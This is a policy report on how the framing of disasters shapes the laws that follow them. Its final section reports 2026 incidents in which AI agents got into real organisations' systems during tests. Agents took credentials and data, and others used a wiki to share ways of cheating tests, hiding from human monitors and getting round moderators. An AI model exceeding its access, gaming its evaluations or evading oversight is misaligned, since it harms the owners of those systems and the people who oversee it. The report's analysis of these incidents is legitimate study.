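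The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The public blamed the captain, who had been drinking and had left the bridge. The NTSB blamed him too, but it also cited the third mate's fatigue and excessive workload, Exxon's failure to supply a fit captain and a rested crew, and weak traffic monitoring by the Coast Guard.

The Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 is best known for requiring tankers to have a second hull, with a gap between the two so that a rock can pierce the outer one without releasing oil. The requirement would have applied to the Exxon Valdez, and the council that manages the Exxon settlement money estimates that a double hull would have cut the spill by more than half. A double hull would not have kept the ship off the reef, so the requirement did not address the main cause of the accident. Other parts of the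 Act did, through checks on mariners' alcohol and drug records, limits on working hours and better vessel tracking.

Double hulls have made oil spills smaller, though they probably account for only part of the worldwide decline in large spills. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin found in 2011 that double hulls reduced the average size of a spill by 62% in tanker accidents and by 20% in tank barge accidents. The worldwide figures are weaker evidence. ITOPF, a spill-response body funded by the shipping industry, counted about 25 spills of over 700 tonnes a year in the 1970s, 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s, 3 in the 2000s and fewer than 2 in the 2010s. Most of that drop came before the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and other countries agreed to phase in double hulls from 1992, so there is no large group of unaffected tankers to compare.

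The law passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill is hard to explain with a simple theory of framing. News coverage focused on reports that the captain was drunk, but Congress responded by regulating tanker design. American officials had argued for double bottoms on tankers in international negotiations during the 1970s and lost, so the idea was already available when the spill created an opportunity to legislate.

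### How the account of the 737 MAX changed

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing reminded airlines that an existing checklist covered the failure, which invited people to blame the crew and the airline's maintenance. After the second, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft and attention moved to the design. Within days the Seattle Times reported that Boeing's safety analysis had understated how far the MCAS flight-control software could move the tail, and that the FAA had delegated much of the assessment to Boeing. By September 2020, when a House committee published its findings, the dominant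 account was about certification, the process by which the FAA approves an aircraft as safe. The earlier account had some basis, since Indonesia's investigators listed the crew's actions and a badly repaired sensor among nine contributing factors, alongside the design.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA more control over company employees who do certification work on its behalf, and orders a review of assumptions about how quickly pilots react. The FAA had dealt with MCAS itself a month earlier by requiring simulator training for pilots and software that compares two sensors and does not keep pushing the nose down.

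The Act would have applied to the 737 MAX, and it deals with the reasons a dangerous design won approval. It is harder to say whether it would have prevented the crashes, partly because giving officials more power to ask questions helps only if they use it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, which a disclosure duty can address. But Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, which was already illegal.

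For more than four months after the first crash, Boeing's explanation was convincing enough to keep the aircraft flying. The account changed only after a second crash. That change mattered a great deal because a law passed before it might have focused on pilot training in poorer countries.

### Would more time have helped?

The five cases give only limited support to the common explanation that legislators pass misdirected laws because they act before the facts are known.

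| Case | Event to law | Best-known provision | Would have applied | Would have prevented or reduced the harm | Reaches the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 11 months | Proof that drugs work | Yes | No | No |
| Love Canal | 28 months | Polluters pay for clean-up | Yes | Probably, if the harm was real | Yes |
| Colgan Air | 18 months | 1,500 flight hours | Only at hiring | Doubtful | No |
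| *Exxon Valdez* | 17 months | Double hulls | Yes | Reduced | No |
| 737 MAX | 26 months | Disclosure and certification | Yes | Possibly | Yes |

The times run from the drug's withdrawal, the declaration of an emergency, the crash or the grounding, and for the 737 MAX from the first crash. The two slowest laws best addressed the main cause. But Congress took slightly longer over Colgan than over the *Exxon Valdez*, and it had the complete Colgan accident report for six months before it voted to require 1,500 flight hours. The report showed that both pilots had more than that.

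In the thalidomide case, the mismatch arose mainly because the remedy was ready before the disaster, as Kefauver wanted proof that drugs worked for reasons unrelated to birth defects. In the Colgan case, the mismatch seems to come more from how the crash was described, since "inexperienced pilots" was a simple and sympathetic account of a complicated failure. But lobbying by bereaved relatives pushed lawmakers in the same direction as the coverage, and the two effects are hard to separate. All five cases are famous, partly because people still argue about them, so they are a poor guide to how often laws passed after ordinary accidents fail to address the causes.

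### Do press panics explain regulation?

If news panics steered regulation in general, risks that attract heavy coverage should have noticeably different rules from risks that attract little. Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin looked for such patterns in *The Government of Risk* (2001), which compares nine British risk regimes. The risks include dog attacks, radon at home and at work, benzene, reoffending by paedophiles, local road accidents and pesticide residues, according to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). The researchers compared the type of risk, public attitudes and organised interests with the size, structure and style of each regime. They found wide variation that no single theory of modern society's attitude to risk could explain.

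Lodge (2011) reports in *Risk, Regulation and Crisis* that a study of nine cases from one country found little evidence that the amount of media attention a risk received was related to how the government regulated it. Such a small sample cannot rule out an influence, and the study measured the amount of attention but not the demands made in the coverage.

An earlier paper covering four of these areas, *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999), gives the public and the press a larger role. It examines whether the state did only the minimum needed where markets and lawsuits fail, and three of the four regimes did not fit. Public and media opinion and well-organised interests all seemed to shape the regimes, sometimes in opposite directions. Surprisingly, the regime for dangerous dogs came closest to the minimum, even though Britain's dog law is a standard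 example of a law passed in panic.

In 1991, after a pit bull badly injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, Parliament quickly passed the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned pit bulls and three other types of dog. The High Court later called it "a notoriously ill-conceived statute" (*Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991*, 2025), and Parliament amended it in 1997 and 2014. The ban would have applied to the dog in Bradford and might have prevented that attack. It does little about careless owners of other dogs, although another section of the Act makes it an offence to let any dog get dangerously out of control in public. The RSPCA (2024), an animal charity that campaigns on the issue, says the evidence suggests that breed bans do not reduce bites. Some state intervention still makes sense, because a passer-by cannot avoid the risk the way a shopper can avoid a product.

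In 2000, two dogs killed a six-year-old boy in a Hamburg schoolyard, and German Chancellor Schröder spoke of "fighting machines", according to Time's *Anger Unleashed*. Officials from all 16 states had met the interior minister about dangerous dogs the month before, so the killing sped up an existing debate. Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared dog laws in several Western European states, looking most closely at Germany and Britain. They concluded that under some political conditions a single bite can leave ministers with little option but to act. Institutions still shaped what ministers did next. When Germany's constitutional court reviewed the national law, it accepted breed as a rough guide to danger for the time being, but told legislators to keep following the research.

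Some governments reject dog breed bans even after attacks. *Panic Policy Making* (Brisbin and Hunter, 2015) examines both adopted and rejected bans in Canada and the United States. This is a better design than starting from the famous bans, because a study of only the bans that passed would find a panic behind most of them and leave out the cases where governments rejected a ban.

Lodge went on to test the direction of press arguments, which the British comparison had left out. Researchers extracted more than a thousand claims about regulation from newspapers during food scandals in Germany, Denmark and the United States between 2005 and 2009, and sorted them by the remedy each implied, such as tougher official control or better information for consumers. In every scandal, at least half of the claims called for tougher official control. Government responses varied more. After inspectors missed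 stores of rotten meat, Germany gave consumers a right to inspection results and further focused inspections on the riskiest businesses. In Denmark, debate shifted to whether the minister had supervised the food agency, and he resigned. After contaminated spinach made people ill, the FDA issued voluntary guidelines.

This study is the closest existing test of whether the remedies promoted in news coverage end up in regulation, and it found a limited match. Because the three countries had different institutions and the scandals differed in severity, the study cannot show what different headlines would have produced. But it does suggest that ministries and agencies can face heavy press demand for control and still do something else.

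### Missing the trigger and still doing good

Many people would say it matters little whether a law addresses the accident that prompted it, as long as the law is a good one. Proof that medicines work is now a basic requirement of drug regulation in most rich countries, and few doctors would want to drop it because thalidomide was the wrong reason to introduce it. Kuran and Sunstein, who criticize these campaigns, accept that they often bring benefits by forcing governments to face neglected problems. Superfund may be an example. Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that cleaning up a site reduced birth defects by 20 to 25% among babies born to mothers living within about two kilometres. But a 2008 study by Greenstone and Justin Gallagher found that clean-ups did little to raise local house prices, which suggests that buyers did not value them highly.

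An accident is only the occasion for a rule, and people should judge the rule by its effects. This defense of laws passed after accidents is weaker when the rule uses up money or attention that a better one needed. Congress had set aside $13.6 billion for Superfund by 1994, while roughly 400,000 Americans a year were dying from tobacco. Kuran and Sunstein also argue that the security measures after TWA 800 may have caused deaths, because they made flying slower and more expensive and so encouraged people to drive, which is more dangerous.

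A misdirected rule can also temporarily take the place of the right one. Congress set a date in the statute for the airline pilot certificate, so it became compulsory in August 2013 whether or not the FAA had finished its work. But airlines had until March 2019, ten years after the Colgan crash, to comply fully with the stall training rule.

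## What changes when a problem is treated as a security matter?

Governments often treat an attack differently from a malfunction, as the response to the crash of TWA flight 800 showed. They act faster, spend more freely and put up with less argument. Political scientists study this as securitisation, the process by which people come to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

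Framing an AI incident as a security breach doesn't always lead officials to treat it as a national threat. To a software engineer, a security problem is a hole in a system that calls for a patch and a letter to the customers, while to a defence minister it is a danger to the country. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers could count as either, so the rules depend a lot on which meaning officials have in mind when they start drafting.

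### A claim and an audience

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They and their colleagues became known as the Copenhagen School. In their view, security is not a measure of how dangerous something is. An issue becomes a security issue when somebody presents it as one and the right people agree. That takes four things:

1. A speaker with enough authority for the claim to count, usually a political leader or senior official and sometimes an expert.
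2. Something whose survival is supposedly at stake, which the theorists call the referent object. It is traditionally the state or the nation, but it can be an economy, a culture or the natural environment.
3. A call for measures that the ordinary rules would not allow, such as secrecy, emergency spending or limits on people's rights.
4. An audience that accepts the claim. Until it does, the speaker has only made a "securitising move".

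*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) quotes securitisation theory's test of success, which is whether the argument makes an audience "tolerate violations of rules that would otherwise have to be obeyed". By this demanding test, a minister who calls AI a national security threat and then publishes a voluntary code has not securitised AI.

The audience is the vaguest part of the theory. Buzan and his co-authors defined it only as the people the speaker is trying to convince, who could be a parliament, a cabinet, the voters or a military alliance. Kamradt-Scott and McInnes (2012), in *The securitisation of pandemic influenza*, treat acceptance as a matter of degree, with some parts of an audience convinced and others not. They also argue that acceptance fades unless somebody renews the claim, and that it depends on events as well as on what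 is said.

The Copenhagen School did not recommend securitisation, and its members generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics because urgency cuts debate short. Unlike the other frames, a security frame that succeeds changes who decides on a remedy and how much they have to explain. The company-conduct frame, for example, suggests a remedy but leaves the usual committees and courts to decide on it.

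### AIDS and the peacekeepers

On 17 July 2000 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1308, on HIV/AIDS. According to a United Nations (2000) press release issued that day, the United States sponsored it, the vote was unanimous, and it was the Council's first resolution on a health issue. Many scholars date the securitisation of AIDS from this vote.

In *Resolution 1308* (2000), the UN Security Council stressed that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and ...", but the measures that followed dealt mostly with peacekeepers. The Council asked the Secretary-General to train them in preventing HIV, and encouraged governments to offer voluntary and confidential testing, counselling and treatment to the personnel they send on missions. On access to treatment for everyone else, it expressed interest in further discussion. More than 30 million people were living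 with HIV at the time, and very few of them were peacekeepers. The Council focused on peacekeepers because it has authority over peacekeeping but not over clinics.

Elbe (2006), in *Should HIV/AIDS be securitized?*, argues that treating the epidemic as a security matter might bring it more attention and money, because governments that ignore a distant epidemic may pay to deal with a threat. But security language also moves the response away from civil society and towards military and intelligence bodies, which have the power to override the civil liberties of people with HIV. It also encourages each state to act out of self-interest and to fund its elites and armed forces first, because they keep the state secure.

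Spending on AIDS in poorer countries did rise, from under $2 billion in 2001 to about $10 billion in 2007, but it is much harder to say how much of that increase the security label produced. The biggest programme was the US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief, which George W. Bush announced in 2003 with a promise of $15 billion over five years and presented mainly as "a work of mercy". By then antiretroviral drugs had also become far cheaper, and activists and churches had lobbied for years.

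*The HIV-AIDS national security nexus*, a doctoral thesis, is more positive about the security label. It finds clear benefits where policymakers presented the disease as a direct threat to national security and made it a priority, with Uganda and Thailand as early examples. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has said that he grasped the scale of the epidemic in 1986, when Cuba tested 60 of his officers and found 18 infected. Uganda is probably the strongest case for the security frame, because its army was at risk and the campaign that followed reached civilians too. The thesis also lists hazards, including the likelihood that UN peacekeepers spread HIV in Cambodia.

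Rushton doubts that the securitisation of AIDS succeeded. He questions whether Resolution 1308 is good evidence of it, and finds that UN bodies never discussed the disease mainly in terms of security. He seems to be right by the Copenhagen School's test, since the Council didn't ask anyone to break a rule. The harms Elbe describes are also mostly warnings about what could happen. By 2008, the American programme had paid for the treatment of about two million people, most of them ordinary civilians.

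Warnings around 2000 that AIDS was a security threat often assumed that African armies had far higher infection rates than civilians and that weak states might collapse. Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae reviewed the evidence in 2006 and found it much thinner than the warnings implied. No state has since collapsed because of AIDS. The exaggerated threat may have raised money for a real emergency, but programmes designed around it would have gone to barracks, while most of the deaths were elsewhere.

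### A flu that was a threat, then wasn't

Influenza is a better test, because the disease has stayed much the same while its status as a security issue has changed. Kamradt-Scott and McInnes trace these changes. The 1918 pandemic killed about 50 million people, and during the Second World War the US Army set up a research division to develop a vaccine. During the Cold War, governments were occupied with nuclear weapons and stopped treating flu as a security issue, although the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed a million people or more.

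Influenza again became a security matter in the 1990s. A new strain, H5N1, killed six of the 18 people it infected in Hong Kong in 1997, and the US Department of Defense set up its own influenza surveillance programme the same year. Doctors, academics, journalists and politicians, including Senators Barack Obama and Richard Lugar, then warned that influenza threatened security. In late 2005 governments agreed to create a UN office to coordinate the response, and between 2005 and 2009 donors allocated more than $4.3 billion to surveillance and preparation. Kamradt-Scott and McInnes attribute much of this to the security framing and suspect it also distorted policy.

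That effect is easy to overstate. By 2005 the virus was spreading among birds across Asia and had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, so a sensible health ministry might have asked for the money even if nobody had called the virus a security threat. But the virus alone cannot explain why the Pentagon ran a surveillance network.

Flu also led to measures that meet the strict test. During the 2009 pandemic, the British government let people collect antiviral drugs without a prescription, which suspended the normal rules for medicines. In 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, then stopped the campaign after some recipients developed a rare paralysis.

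The 2009 pandemic was far milder than planners had assumed. Abraham (2011) writes in *The Chronicle of a Disease Foretold* that much of the science behind the planning proved wrong, and that health officials had pressed developing countries with other priorities to spend heavily on pandemic exercises and to change how they raised poultry. These measures were misdirected in an unusual way, because they addressed a real danger that did not arrive when expected. After Covid-19, the exercises look less wasteful than they did in 2011.

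Some of Elbe's worries fit flu better than AIDS. In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of H5N1 with the World Health Organization's laboratories, because foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. If each country prepares to defend itself, a country with the virus and no vaccine has little reason to cooperate. Enemark, in *Is Pandemic Flu a Security Threat?*, likewise accepts that the security label can bring resources but warns that it can lead to ineffective or unjust emergency measures. McInnes and Roemer-Mahler, in *From security to risk*, suggest that the language of risk is less divisive, because it sounds scientific and still conveys a need for action.

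### When computers became a matter of national security

Computing brought together the technical and national-defence meanings of security. Hansen and Nissenbaum describe cyber security as computer security plus securitisation. A 1991 report by an American scientific board used both meanings. The board defined security as protecting data against unwanted disclosure, modification or destruction, then warned that a terrorist might soon "do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb".

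Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three habits of argument that are especially strong in this field:

- Hypersecuritisation is the use of scenarios in which one attack sets off a chain of disasters, through power grids, banks, transport and armed forces, even though nothing like it has happened.
- Everyday security practices connect those scenarios to people's own experience. Someone who has had a card number stolen finds it easier to believe that hackers could loot a bank. The same person also becomes a potential culprit, because an infected home computer can help an attacker.
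- Technification hands the problem to experts. Most people can't judge a claim about network defences, so a political decision can pass as a technical one.

The third habit, treating a problem as technical, matters most for regulation. When a government calls a problem both urgent and technical, ordinary politicians have two reasons to stay out of it. Hansen and Nissenbaum therefore warn against mistaking a technical response for a calm one. Moving an issue from the military to engineers makes it less heated but doesn't bring back public debate.

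Hansen and Nissenbaum test the theory on Estonia. In April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, ethnic Russians protested, and floods of internet traffic then shut down the websites of the president, parliament, newspapers and the two largest banks. The New York Times called it the first real war in cyberspace, and Estonia's defence minister spoke of a national security situation. Estonia wanted its allies to treat the attack as a military one, but they declined. Nobody could prove that the Russian state was responsible, and as one British newspaper put it, "in Estonia no one died". NATO did send experts, and over the following year it adopted a cyber defence policy and backed a new defence centre in Tallinn. Hansen and Nissenbaum call this a partial success.

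That June, a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency left 20,000 Danes without their medication. Hansen and Nissenbaum mention it only in passing, but it may well have endangered more people's health than the attack on Estonia had. It had no attacker, so there was nothing for a military alliance to do.

In the mid-1990s Richard Hundley and Robert Anderson used the term "cyberspace safety" for dangers that come from the unpredictability of computer systems rather than from a hostile person. Misalignment in an AI agent belongs in that category. The political idea of cyber security developed around enemies, however, so an official who treats an AI incident as a cyber security matter will probably look for one.

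### Telling people about a breach

Most computer security law has nothing to do with emergencies. The most common kind is the breach-notification law, which requires an organisation to tell people when it has lost control of their personal information. California passed the first one in 2002. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced it, later listed its causes as a spelling error, an unrelated concern with digital signatures, a page-three news story and several other accidents. It also helped that an intruder had broken into a state payroll database containing legislators' own details.

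The law spread after an incident in 2005. Criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts with ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, and bought records on about 163,000 people. Congress held at least four hearings that year on whether notification would reduce identity theft. Eight states adopted laws in 2005 and 19 in 2006, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

The laws vary, but they generally define a breach as the "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises the data's security, and personal information as a name together with something like a driving licence or credit card number. In about half the states, the duty to notify begins when an unauthorised person has probably acquired the data. Elsewhere it begins only if harm to consumers is likely. The law of the customer's home state applies, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's data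 must follow California's rules. Penalties ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida.

Legislators expected data breach disclosure laws to have two effects. People notified of a breach could freeze their credit or watch their accounts, and companies would spend more on security to avoid having to notify people. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether the laws reduced identity theft, using complaints from all 50 states for 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not, after allowing for national trends and permanent differences between states. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

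The estimate is fragile. A 2008 version of the study found no statistically significant effect, as iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* reported at the time. A later draft, using more years of data, put the reduction at 5.7%, with a plausible range from 1.7% to 9.8%. The effect was significant about a year after adoption but not at six or eighteen months. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

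The size of the 5.7% reduction is also a little suspicious. In the draft, Romanosky and colleagues convert it into money by applying it to all reported identity theft, including theft through stolen wallets and mail. The surveys they cite trace only 12% to 35% of cases to companies. To cut the total by 5.7%, the laws would have had to prevent between a sixth and a half of the thefts that began with a company. That's a lot to expect from notification letters that many people ignore. Fewer than 10% of ChoicePoint's victims took up its offer of free credit monitoring.

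Later studies are less encouraging. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) finds no drop in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data, after states passed these laws. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) looked for the loss of customers that is supposed to frighten companies. They followed revenue at 302 stores of one American retailer for 20 weeks around the announcement of a large breach and found no sign that customers stayed away. One retailer can't settle the question, but Telang also co-wrote the 2011 study, so he was not trying to discredit it.

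In an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Kesari (2024) reports that the basic duty to tell consumers about data breaches had a small effect on reports of identity theft, while a duty to tell state regulators cut them by about 10%. Laws that required notices even for low-risk breaches increased reports by 4%. Unlike customers, regulators can compare incidents and punish repeat offenders. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024), a study of the European rules, adds that notices to regulators also produce statistics.

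Lawmakers who copy state breach laws for AI would also copy their definition of a breach. A typical state breach law would not have required anyone to report the altered orders unless Marlow's agent had also taken patients' personal details.

### Was Cambridge Analytica a breach?

The closest parallel to the argument over AI incidents began on 17 March 2018, when the Observer in London and the New York Times reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the Facebook data of some 50 million people. The Observer called it a "major data breach" in its headline. Facebook later raised the figure to as many as 87 million.

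Nobody had broken in. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had made a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let an app collect information about its users' friends as well, which is how a quiz with 270,000 users reached tens of millions of people. Kogan then passed the data to the consultancy, which Facebook's rules forbade. Three accounts of this competed:

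- Newspapers described a breach, with the public as victims of a theft.
- Facebook blamed a dishonest developer. One of its lawyers wrote that "the claim that this is a data breach is completely false", since no one had stolen a password or got into its systems.
- Critics such as the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci agreed with Facebook that this was no breach in the technical sense, and thought that made it worse. The platform had done what its designers built it to do, which was to collect people's data and let others use it.

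Facebook's denial of a breach was accurate but did not help the company. It was also legally convenient, because state breach laws would not have applied to "likes" and friend lists that an app had permission to collect, and Facebook had not told the people affected when it learned of the transfer in December 2015.

The American government's main response came in July 2019 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted a new 20-year order. The table compares the order's terms with the remedy each account implied.

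| Account | Remedy it implied | What the 2019 order contains |
|---|---|---|
| Data breach | Better security, notification | A security programme and encrypted passwords; a report to the FTC within 30 days when an outside developer misuses the data of 500 or more users |
| Dishonest developer | Stricter policing of apps | Developers must justify the data they want and certify that they follow the rules, or lose access |
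| Working as designed | Limits on collecting and using data | A privacy review before each new product, but no general limit on what Facebook may collect |

The order also required Facebook to set up a privacy committee on its board and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally. These requirements belong to a fourth frame, company conduct. That frame shaped the order most because Facebook had promised the FTC, in an earlier settlement that took effect in 2012, not to mislead users about their privacy. The Commission could therefore punish a broken promise without deciding whether the event was a breach. Its complaint said that Facebook had let users believe they could restrict their posts to friends, while apps that those friends used could still collect the posts.

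The word "breach" did influence the order, though in an altered form. The drafters knew the facts of the case and defined a reportable incident to fit them, as one in which an outside developer obtained or used data in violation of Facebook's terms. A company must therefore report the misuse of access it had granted, which the state laws do not require.

The settlement reflected the critics' account least. Two of the five commissioners, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Slaughter, voted against it, and Chopra objected that it left alone the advertising business that gave Facebook its reasons to gather so much data. Facebook had already closed the flaw that Kogan used when it ended apps' access to friends' data in 2015. The order therefore came too late to matter if that flaw was the main cause, and it didn't address the main cause if that was the business model.

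The timing is the best evidence that coverage mattered. The Guardian reported the essentials in December 2015, in a story about Ted Cruz's presidential campaign that described the data as harvested, but there was little official reaction. In 2018, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating nine days after the new reports. The effect of the word "breach" is hard to separate from other changes, because by then there was also a whistleblower, much more coverage, and Trump was president. Coverage may have prompted the FTC to act, but the 2012 settlement determined what action it could take.

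In California, the security label limited when people could sue over their data. Legislators passed a privacy act in June 2018, mainly to head off a ballot initiative that Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had launched the year before. The act's preamble mentions Cambridge Analytica, and the act lets people tell companies not to sell their data. But it lets them sue only over breaches, meaning the theft or disclosure of sensitive details because of poor security, so the people whose data Kogan collected for Cambridge Analytica could not have sued under it.

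### From safety to security

In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed the bodies they had set up in 2023 to test advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

The British announcement said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defence and intelligence establishment. This is a small-scale example of the shift in venue that Elbe described. Yet Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change",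 and Ian Hogarth, who stayed on as chair, said the focus had been on security from the start.

The UK AI Security Institute's publications suggest that it kept most of its original research topics after changing "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. When it began, it planned to test for misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of human control. In July 2025, it launched a £15 million fund for research on preventing misalignment. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, covered loss of control alongside cyber attacks and biological and chemical risks, and also examined people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The clearest loss is its work on bias. British regulators still deal with discrimination, but none of them tests unreleased models.

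The American change went further on paper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", but the remit he gave the centre was largely about national security. The centre would test for demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden malicious functions in foreign AI systems. It would also resist what Lutnick called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The earlier institute had defined safety broadly enough to include individual rights.

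The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office and four months before the renaming, so the change of government explains her departure better than the change of name does. In 2024 the institute had signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and tested their models before release, together with its British counterpart. The renamed centre continued this testing, and in September 2025 it was still working with both companies on weaknesses in their products. That month it also published an evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The security remit had also made the developer's nationality part of the test, and the centre counted how often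 the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

Neither renaming meets the Copenhagen School's definition of securitisation, because neither government used it to take emergency powers or make testing compulsory. In both countries the word "security" mainly narrowed a remit, and ministers presented the narrower remit as good for business. That is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the theory, and it suggests that a government can use the label to do less as easily as to do more.

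The security label affects misalignment differently depending on how officials define a threat. In January 2026 the American centre asked for public comments on how to secure AI agents. Most of its examples involved an attacker, such as someone who plants instructions for an agent to read, but it also listed models that pursue misaligned objectives without any tampering.

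## How were the AI incidents of 2026 described, and by whom?

Within months of that request, AI agents were misusing other organisations' computer systems with no attacker directing them. Four cases became public between July and September 2026, three caused by OpenAI's models and one by Anthropic's. In all four, the models got past limits that their developers had set or believed they had set.

The dates matter because whoever speaks first usually gets to choose the first description.

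| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | About 10–12 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From mid-May | Undisclosed, but weeks before September | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September |
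| Medicare statistics (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Some of the agents concluded that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and over a few days they took some internal data and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the break-in, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

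OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 runs of hacking tests, Claude models got into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that everything was simulated and that they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment. In the worst case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

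DseWiki, a forum for German-speaking programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents then filled it with 15,000 to 18,000 posts, depending on who was counting. Anyone could edit the site, so this was not a break-in in the ordinary sense. The agents swapped tips on how to cheat in OpenAI's tests and hide from human monitors. When the moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others to find. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers, reconstructed all this from the site's edit history.

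The Medicare case began when OpenAI gave an agent an ordinary research task on public spending on medicines. The agent got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, and read public and non-public files. The portal holds aggregate figures, and the government found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. Most of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out day by day. An Associated Press story in September, ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the breach to 18 July. That is probably a mistake for 18 June, because it was still the 18th in California when the agent got in.

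### What the companies called it

Hugging Face did not know whose models were responsible when it announced the intrusion, so its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an "agentic attacker" and speculated about whether the attacker was using a hosted model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one. The company listed the flaws it had closed and the credentials it had replaced, and said it had told the police. The disclosure framed the event entirely as a security breach, which was reasonable on 16 July. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) used the same frame and called the case one of the first documented cyberattacks driven by an AI agent. A day later, Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) traced the attack to OpenAI's own test but still called it a "breach".

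OpenAI filed its 21 July statement under "Security" and described an "unprecedented cyber incident", a label that spread worldwide. The statement does not use the word "misaligned", although the company did write that it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, along with their protections and monitoring during tests. By 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was using "misaligned" or "misalignment" more than a dozen times and calling the incident a "warning shot".

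The most likely reason for the change is that OpenAI had learned more. In the intervening weeks, its staff had reviewed the models' written reasoning and found patterns of cheating that went back to training. But METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, published their own report on the models' alignment the same day, and an account from OpenAI that covered only security would have looked odd beside it.

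The label also affected what the public learned. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face case as a traditional security incident because it had harmed the security of OpenAI and others, so the company investigated at once and went public the next day. It classified the wiki incident as misalignment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it resembled misalignment the company had already described. Companies have been announcing breaches for two decades but have almost no practice at announcing misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged this in an X post quoted by Gizmodo, writing that it was "past time for us to define standards".

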